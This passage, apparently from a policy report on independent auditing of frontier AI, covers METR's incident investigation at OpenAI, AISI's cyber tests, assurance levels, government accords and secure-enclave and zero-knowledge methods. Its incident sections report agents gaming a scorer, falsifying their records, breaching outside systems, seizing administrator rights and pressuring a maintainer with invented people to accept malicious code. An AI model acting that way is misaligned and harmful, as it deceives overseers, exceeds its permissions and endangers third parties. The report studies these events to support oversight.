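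METR could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not change an instruction and see whether the model would attack again. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a set helps in reconstructing an attack but is a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of it. After METR noted the gaps in a draft, OpenAI searched for any use of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded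 that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

METR was able to answer most of the agreed questions. The trouble began mainly with agents that had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal the answers. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their task. Many also looked for ways to falsify their own records because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, and all those METR found were small tests.

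Much of this depended on the written reasoning. Someone with only network logs could have shown that agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but would have struggled to work out why.

METR was not certain that its evidence was intact. By 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. It also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw nothing that contradicted this.

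The investigators also had more material than a human team could read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. An auditor with a few more weeks could have checked more by hand. If given a choice of models, an auditor could also have used another company's to read the transcripts.

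OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. In return, METR could state on the report's cover whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. It wrote that they had not, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but without this statement they could not have told whether the redactions mattered.

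### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a different kind of access. It ran the models itself to measure how well they could hack. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network.

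As a trusted testing partner, AISI was able to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a capable human attacker's. Neither choice was unusual for this kind of test.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, that this depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable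 agent.

Some of the causes lay in the test itself. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its security team noticed the problem through general monitoring on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

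Developers' own tests can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations, all built by an evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. The usual cyber safeguards were off here too.

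Anthropic found the fourth case partly because it was preparing for an outside review. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January. METR had not yet told Anthropic anything about these transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

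These incidents are a good reason to attach conditions to deep access. A law that entitles auditors to test a model without its safeguards should also require them to contain it, and should specify who is liable if they fail. AISI has since planned tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether" the models "behave as expected". Smaller evaluators may struggle to pay for this, so a developer might reasonably offer them its own secure test environment, provided the developer cannot watch or influence their tests.

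AISI's follow-up work also raises doubts about how far auditors can trust a model's written reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. An auditor who accepted such a remark could dismiss the behaviour the test was meant to find.

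| | METR at OpenAI | AISI's cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain an incident | Measure hacking ability |
| Models | Records of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol; only the latter available to query | Seven models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Extent of access | Six days on site | 122 runs |
| Safeguards | Cyber filters off for METR's analysis | Cyber filters off; internet access on |
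| Written reasoning | Raw, in about 1,300 transcripts | Analysed after the incident and in replays |
| Publication | METR's report, subject to OpenAI's redactions | AISI's reports, with a separate analysis by Anthropic |

Anthropic analysed the same runs separately, so readers can check the evaluator's account against the developer's. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI on the basic conditions and counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as containing unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Neither AISI's test nor METR's investigation amounted to an audit of the company that made the model.

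### Graded levels of assurance

The phrase "independently audited" could describe three weeks of queries or several years with full access to a company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit deserves, based on what the auditor has seen and how much they have had to take on trust. Each level adds to the access given at the one below it.

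| Level | Typical duration | Main access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the system, with written reasoning and output scores; filters on or off; company statements; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
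| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; removal of all safeguards; sample logs; some training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
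| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice; several separate audit teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in cryptography |

If a company claims that its model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack, an AAL-1 auditor could spend three weeks questioning the model and report finding no evidence that it can. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests to see whether the company had selected favourable results, check that staff had followed the release rules and confirm that customers were getting the model being audited. An AAL-3 auditor would also look for other models the company had not mentioned. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the company might be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

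They think all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Very roughly, they estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

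METR's investigation does not fit any of these levels well. It lasted only six days and METR could not query the main model, so it falls short of AAL-1 in those respects. Yet METR based most of its findings on direct evidence, including material that auditors might never see in a routine AAL-1 audit. METR also used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free, enough to pay for many AAL-1 audits. The levels work better for regular audits than for investigations of a single event, where a narrow question can justify very deep access to a small part of a company.

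The levels could still help governments write rules. A law that requires "an audit" lets a company choose the cheapest kind, but requiring AAL-2 would entitle the auditor to interview staff and read past incident records. The law would need to define the terms of each level, because the published descriptions mostly list "typical" access. Companies might also advertise a level without explaining its limits. An AAL-1 certificate could mislead customers who did not know that the auditor had largely taken the company's word for how it runs its other systems.

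### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for artificial intelligence.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

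- controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors

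The layers resemble the internal checks at banks and other large companies. A board committee that hears directly from the outside auditor can make it harder for managers to hide bad findings. But the auditor examines the company's controls, which is a narrower subject than the safety of its models. An auditor might find that every control works as designed and still doubt that the controls are strict enough.

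Mascellino's summary mentions no minimum access for the auditor, no test of independence and no duty to publish. A company could apparently meet the commitment by hiring a firm that reads policies and interviews managers, or by giving specialists access to its most capable unreleased models. In either case, the findings would go to the board committee, and the public might not see them.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in December at a meeting with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its board committee meet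 to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

This order is slightly awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. It might help if the auditor pointed out weak standards early, but an auditor that helps to write the standards may later find it hard to criticise them.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now, a company that hires no auditor, or gives its auditor very little access, risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

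If the United States ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention and chose to address private companies through "other appropriate measures", it could cite the Accord as one of them, since the convention's explanatory report accepts voluntary measures. The Accord would be much weaker evidence of compliance for a country that had agreed to apply Article 16 to companies, because that article obliges the state to require testing and the Accord is voluntary.

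### Government vetting, state laws and bills

The US government can also examine models itself if the developer agrees. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets federal agencies spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks, according to Newsday. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Ninety days would have left time to design new tests, repeat them and check whether the developer had fixed any faults before release, but the delay would have hurt companies whose models may lead the field for only a few months.

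Outsiders have had trouble judging how this vetting works, and in September a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers its own rules, and that a government reviewing frontier models must be open to public oversight.

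State law mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that had used none could probably comply by saying so. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill passed by the legislature, SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports and does not require an outside audit.

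These laws don't give auditors a right to demand access, but they can still help indirectly. If a company publishes a promise to have outsiders test each major model, the state may be able to act when the company breaks it. Customers and journalists can also compare companies, and may ask a developer that reports no outside evaluation to explain why.

Congress is considering more intrusive rules in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could see decisions as staff made them, much as an AAL-3 auditor would, instead of reconstructing them later from company records. Evaluators at OpenAI might also have noticed the unauthorised message boards there in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI's own staff were present and did not prevent it. Evaluators who spend years inside a company can grow too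 close to its staff, so a government would probably need to rotate them. They would also be government officials, so they could hardly count as independent when the government was the company's customer.

### Speed and dependence

METR's investigation is strong evidence that voluntary access can work quickly. The investigators arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and published their report less than a month later. By comparison, as of early December, the EU's AI Office was not publicly known to have gone beyond requesting information. It has to follow procedures that protect companies from arbitrary demands, and these take time.

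Voluntary terms can also change as evaluators discover what they need. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text METR's analysis agents could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and lifted the cyber filters that had been interfering with METR's analysis. A legislature would be unlikely to think of either measure in advance. Developers had similarly let AISI switch off their filters without needing a statute to define what a filter is.

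But OpenAI made each of these concessions at its own discretion. It could have ended the work after two days, when METR had seen about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. It also decided which weeks METR could study. METR openly accepted these limits, but readers could not learn from the investigation whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, because it left out the earlier events. In these cases the companies widened access or cooperated, and there is no sign that either cut an evaluator off. That is encouraging, although a company with more to hide would be less likely to invite outside evaluators.

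Depending on developers for invitations can affect an evaluator's work even when the company behaves well. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and admits that this influenced some of its decisions on drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt its good faith. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider how a report might affect future invitations.

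It therefore seems wrong to leave access entirely to agreement, though there is good reason to leave many of the details to it. A law could require an outside investigation after a serious incident, let an authority set its scope after hearing from the company, and require the company to preserve the model and its records. OpenAI may have had sound security reasons to lock away the model behind the attack, but investigators should have some safe way to test it. The parties could then agree on computing limits, office space and the exact format of the data.

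The law would also have to settle who decides on redactions. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts of raw reasoning, and only OpenAI and METR know how much its competitors would have learned from the missing excerpts.

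## Protecting secrets and personal data during an audit

OpenAI's redactions to METR's report protected intellectual property, but an audit can expose other sensitive information. An auditor may learn trade secrets, such as how a company selects its training data. A model's weights are usually also a trade secret, but they need stronger protection because anyone who copies them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and no court can undo that. An audit can also expose the personal data of people who have no part in it, such as the claimants in a benefits agency's files. The auditor's findings can themselves be dangerous if they describe a way around a safeguard.

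Training methods, model weights and personal data each need a different kind of protection. A confidentiality agreement may be enough for a training method, because the company can sue a competitor that uses the method. An agreement would hardly deter someone who wanted to steal the weights, so the company has to prevent them from being copied. To protect personal data, an agency can remove names from its records or release only totals.

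Some audit findings would help attackers if published at once, but much of the need for secrecy ends once the company has fixed the flaw. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models to US and UK government researchers in 2025, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the developers had provided deep access to their systems.

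### Paragraph 62 of the explanatory report

Article 8 of the Framework Convention requires adequate transparency. Paragraph 62 of the explanatory report notes that disclosure may conflict with privacy, trade secrets, national security, the rights of third parties, public order or judicial independence. It says Parties should "strike a proper balance between various competing interests" without altering the underlying human rights law.

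The paragraph gives no rule for finding this balance. It doesn't rank the interests, name anyone to weigh them or put the burden of proof on either side. Suppose the vendor of the agency's fraud-scoring tool refuses to show an auditor its source code. One country could order the vendor to hand it over, another could accept the refusal, and both could say they had struck a balance. Paragraph 57 makes information about algorithms subject to security and commercial considerations, but refers to paragraph 62 for the details.

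Paragraph 62 also does not distinguish between publishing a secret and showing it to one person who must keep it. EU law relies heavily on this distinction.

### How EU law handles disputed secrets

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The duty also protects inspections and audits, so an official should not leak the plan for an unannounced visit.

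Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and using their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion protects claimants, but it could leave an authority without evidence if the company appeals. The authority could reasonably argue that it needs the files until the deadline for appeals has passed.

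The rules are stricter when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves. The technical documentation stays on their premises, and only market surveillance staff with the right security clearance may read it.

Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Other Parties to the Framework Convention would probably need such an agreement before the EU could send them audit details. The article may not bind an auditor whom a company hires voluntarily, because that auditor is not clearly applying the Act. If it doesn't, the auditor's contract has to require confidentiality.

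The Trade Secrets Directive (EU, 2016) defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. By this definition, even an embarrassing error rate might qualify, since a vendor could lose customers if it came out.

Some of the directive's provisions help auditors, however. Under Article 3, acquiring or disclosing a secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it, so a statute that gives auditors access overrides the vendor's objection. Article 3 also lets people learn secrets by testing a product that is available to the public, which should cover much black-box testing of public chatbots. Article 5 protects people who reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the general public interest. An auditor who found unlawful discrimination could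 rely on this exception, but one who found only that a tool was mediocre probably could not.

In trade secret lawsuits, Article 9 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive lets judges limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The court can publish its decision without the secret passages. This procedure doesn't apply to audits, but a national audit law could copy it.

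*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerns who rules on a company's claim of secrecy. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the company had reached the score, and it withheld part of the answer as a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the company did provide suggested that CK was creditworthy, although its actual assessment had found the opposite.

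The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. If the company thought this would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much CK could see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the balance depends on the case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

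An auditor cannot rely directly on this judgment because it concerns a person's right to information about an automated decision. But the procedure would suit audits well. The vendor of the fraud-scoring tool would show the disputed code to an authority whose staff are bound to secrecy, and the authority would decide how much of it, if any, the auditor could see.

An auditor may need different information from a claimant, so the authority should not automatically give both the same material. The Austrian court had appointed an expert, who wanted the mathematical formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation for CK, but an expert checking whether the company's account was true might need that formula.

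Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects the judgment to lead to disputes over when and how companies should consult the authority, and to more work for authorities. The judgment also gives no detailed test for weighing the interests. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes one that Germany's Federal Court of Justice used in a 2024 competition case, where disclosure had to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". Using that test, if an auditor wanted the source code to find out why the tool flags seasonal workers, the authority could ask whether the code might contain the cause, whether past claims could answer the question instead, and whether the likely benefit justified the risk to the vendor.

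### Personal data in the test records

Auditors checking for discrimination often need the data that the law protects most strictly, such as data on ethnicity or health. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the 2026 omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The benefits agency could therefore use data on claimants' ethnicity, if it had any, to check the fraud-scoring tool for bias.

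The same safeguards apply as before, including the rule in Article 10(5) of the original Act that other parties may not access the data. It is unclear whether this rule excludes an independent auditor. An auditor who processes the data on the agency's instructions might not count as another party, but following those instructions could make the auditor less independent.

The auditor could avoid this problem by writing the test and having the agency run it and return only the number of right and wrong decisions for each group. Zaccour and colleagues found that such totals are usually reliable, but the auditor would still need to check that the agency had used the right records, perhaps by watching the agency run the test.

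Totals can also identify people when a group is small. If a table shows one seasonal worker in a village and one fraud investigation, the neighbours may know who was investigated. The agency could hide all counts below ten, but this might also hide errors that affect small minorities.

### Confidentiality agreements and publication terms

When no law gives an auditor access, the contract usually determines what the auditor may see and publish. Casper and colleagues recommend legal safeguards alongside technical and physical ones, and note that audits in other industries already use them. The same kind of contract term can protect a secret or hide a bad result, depending on how the parties write it.

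| Term | Protects a secret when | Conceals a finding when |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | It lists the protected material, such as weights and training methods | It covers everything the auditor learns, including faults |
| Limit on publication | It delays details of a flaw until the company has had time to fix it | It has no end date or gives the company a veto |
| Company review of drafts | The company points out errors and secrets, and the auditor decides what to change | The company can rewrite the conclusions |
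| Redacted public report and full confidential report | A regulator has the full report and can check what is missing | Only the company and the auditor can compare the two |

An auditor can often report a finding without revealing the vendor's trade secrets. For example, the auditor could publish that a tool wrongly flags seasonal workers twice as often as other claimants, which reveals nothing about how the vendor built it. An explanation of which inputs cause the problem, and how much weight each one has, might help a competitor, so the auditor could give it only to the agency and the vendor. An agreement that makes both the finding and the explanation confidential protects the vendor's reputation as well as its technology.

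Confidentiality agreements should also let the auditor report suspected lawbreaking to an authority. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive may protect such a report anyway, but a small audit firm might not want to test this in court against a much larger company.

A fixed deadline, like the 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, works well for security flaws. Without one, a company could prevent publication indefinitely by never fixing the flaw. If the company needs longer, the auditor could publish that a serious flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it.

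A company's review of a draft can improve an audit, as OpenAI's review of METR's draft did. But the company may also press for milder conclusions under the guise of correcting facts. A contract could require the company to comment in writing and let the auditor publish any comments it rejects.

A redacted report is more trustworthy if someone besides the auditor and the company can read the original. A regulator with the full text of METR's report could have checked METR's statement about the redactions and decided whether each excerpt contained a trade secret.

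### Company premises and remote interfaces

A company can also let an auditor work with secret material without handing it over. The simplest way is to invite the auditor to its offices. The company loads the agreed files onto a computer with no internet connection, and the auditor runs tests under supervision. Before the auditor leaves, a security officer checks that the notes and results contain no weights or personal data.

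When an auditor tests a model under supervision on the company's computer, the supervisors may learn what the auditor is looking for. Because the company controls the computer, the auditor also has to check that the model on it is the one in use. A security officer who can remove anything from the results could end up censoring them, so the contract should let the officer remove only specified secrets.

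Auditors can avoid the travel by using a remote interface. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on a model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. The auditor might send a program that measures how the model's internal values change when a claim mentions seasonal work. The company's server, which holds the parameters, runs the program and returns only the result. The auditor could also have the server retrain a copy of the model for testing and delete it afterward.

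If the interface returned everything an auditor requested, a dishonest one could extract the weights piece by piece. The company can slow this by limiting how much data leaves each day. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take about five and a half years. The limit doesn't rule out theft, because someone can train a cheaper imitation on a model's answers without copying its weights.

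When an auditor tests a model through a remote interface, the company can normally see every request. The auditor's test questions therefore need protection too, because the company could train its next model to answer them well, perhaps without meaning to.

### Protected computing environments

A protected computing environment, or secure enclave, can keep both sides' secrets safe. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The processor also hashes the software running inside and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Outsiders can use this signed hash, called an attestation, to check what software will handle their data.

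In August 2026, Google announced a test of this method on one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present it as the first of its kind on a proprietary model of this class. One evaluator was AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, which used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own questions. The software came from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

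1. The company prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Both sides check the attestation to confirm which software the enclave is running.
4. Each side sends its material to the enclave through an encrypted connection.
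5. Each side reviews the other's code. It can accept blacked-out sections if a program confirms that they use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

AVERI's questions, which no model had processed before, covered areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves. The technical report gives no scores for the model, but both organisations completed their evaluations.

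The procedure was less strict in practice than on paper. Google's code contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not confirm the hash of some of the enclave's software, because they could not rebuild it exactly.

The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. Google owned the model and provided the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator who distrusted Google would not have found this very reassuring. The test would be more convincing if the enclave ran on another company's cloud and someone else verified the attestation.

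*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used an old public model and five rows of data as stand-ins for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving what to run, even though they were all on the same call. NIST, the US standards agency, is now working with OpenMined on such evaluations and expects the research to inform voluntary standards, which might shorten these discussions.

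Enclaves can also produce a public record of an audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the auditor and the company each load encrypted material into an enclave. The enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. A user can later use a second enclave to confirm that an answer came from the audited model. This would help the benefits agency show that the tool scoring its claims is the one that passed the audit.

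The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on ordinary processors because the enclave did not support graphics processors. Running the model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor without an enclave, and was about 110 times slower. At those rates, an audit of 3,000 queries with 500-token answers would take over nine days and cost about $87, instead of about two hours and $2. The cost would be tolerable for an audit, but the delay could be a problem before a release.

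The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a common knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. An audit of a compressed model might therefore miss an ability that the original has. Newer hardware largely removes these problems for models of this size. Trask, Messing and colleagues report that an enclave on the H100 adds less than 5% to the computing load.

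Security researchers have found several ways to extract secrets from enclaves, and both sides have to trust the manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. Repeating the audit makes its result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because breaking any one of the enclaves can leak them.

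### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An auditor could use one to confirm that a hidden model passed a test, without trusting a chip manufacturer. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for an insurer's model, and the vendor of the fraud-scoring tool could follow similar steps.

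The auditor first sends the vendor a set of test claims with known outcomes. The vendor then commits to its model. It combines the model h with a random number ρ and publishes the result:

com = Commit(h; ρ)

The commitment works like a sealed envelope. The auditor cannot work out the model from it, and the vendor cannot later claim to have committed to a different model. Without the random number, the auditor could guess likely formulas, calculate a commitment for each and look for a match. The vendor commits to its training data in the same way.

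The two sides have already agreed on a rule f that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, such as "at least 95% of claims scored correctly". The vendor runs the model in private and produces a proof that

f(h, training data, test data) = 1

and that h and the training data are the ones it committed to. The auditor checks the proof and, if it is valid, can sign the commitment. When the tool later scores a real claim, the vendor can attach another proof that the same model produced the score.

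Many proof systems make this check possible by turning the calculation into an equation between two polynomials. If the vendor has cheated, the two sides are different polynomials, and different polynomials of degree d can be equal at no more than d points. The auditor tests the equation at a point chosen at random from p possibilities, so the probability that a false proof passes is at most d/p. If d is a million and p is 10⁷⁶, this limit is 1 in 10⁷⁰. The proof also hides the values that could reveal the weights.

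The hard part is producing the proof, because a neural network involves an enormous number of calculations. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) report in *ZKTorch* that earlier general-purpose methods are too inefficient for today's large models, and that earlier specialised methods are hard to adapt to new models. Their system breaks a model into basic operations, proves each with a method designed for it, and combines the results into one short proof. Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier zero-knowledge system as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. If proofs took 100 times as long as their prototype, the nine-day audit would take about two and a half years.

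Proofs are more practical for small models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system that proves a vendor trained a decision tree under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and the training data secret. Many fraud-scoring tools are simple enough for such methods. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that anyone can check a short proof without the computing power needed to make it. Customers could then verify a result themselves instead of trusting the auditor.

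A valid proof can still mislead, because the vendor sees the test claims before it commits to a model. Luck and colleagues built a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit data but under 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The proof was valid, but it applied only to the cases in the test. The researchers also examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating.

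The remedy is to make the company commit to its model before the auditor tests it on fresh data. The auditor also needs new data for each audit if the company saw the old data. The benefits agency could draw a new random sample of claims every year, but it might soon run out of cases of rare events, such as large-scale fraud by organised groups.

Zero-knowledge proofs also restrict what an auditor can discover. The auditor has to define the rule f before the test, so a proof cannot reveal a fault that the auditor did not anticipate. Proofs therefore suit routine checks better than investigations. For example, they can be used to confirm each month that a retrained tool still meets its accuracy target.

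### Is deep access too dangerous?

Companies have a serious argument against deep access, since every extra person or computer that can reach a model's weights creates another opportunity for theft. When Google lobbied on the AI Act in 2021, it also argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that argument unsubstantiated, and it is wrong for some security faults. For example, an auditor who tests only inputs and outputs might never find a hidden code that makes a fraudulent claim score zero.

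The argument about theft is most convincing when auditors would get their own copy of the weights. A small auditing firm could not protect a frontier model as well as its developer does, and a state-backed thief would probably attack the firm first. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret. But auditors don't need a copy if they work on the developer's premises or use a remote interface or an enclave. The developer's engineers already work with the weights, and a few supervised visitors would add fairly little to the risk.

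Enclaves are not ready for the largest models. The Google pilot ran on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model of 2,000 gigabytes would need at least 25 such processors. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between many linked processors could leak information about the model. Until researchers solve such problems, auditors of the largest models will mostly have to work on the developer's premises or through its interface, where it is harder to keep their tests secret.

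The approval process also limits what auditors can do in an enclave. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, approving 40 separate tests would take about 18 hours of joint meetings. This would be very frustrating for an investigator who chooses each test after seeing the previous result. The two sides could approve a general set of tools in advance, but each tool they add makes it harder to be sure that nothing can leak.

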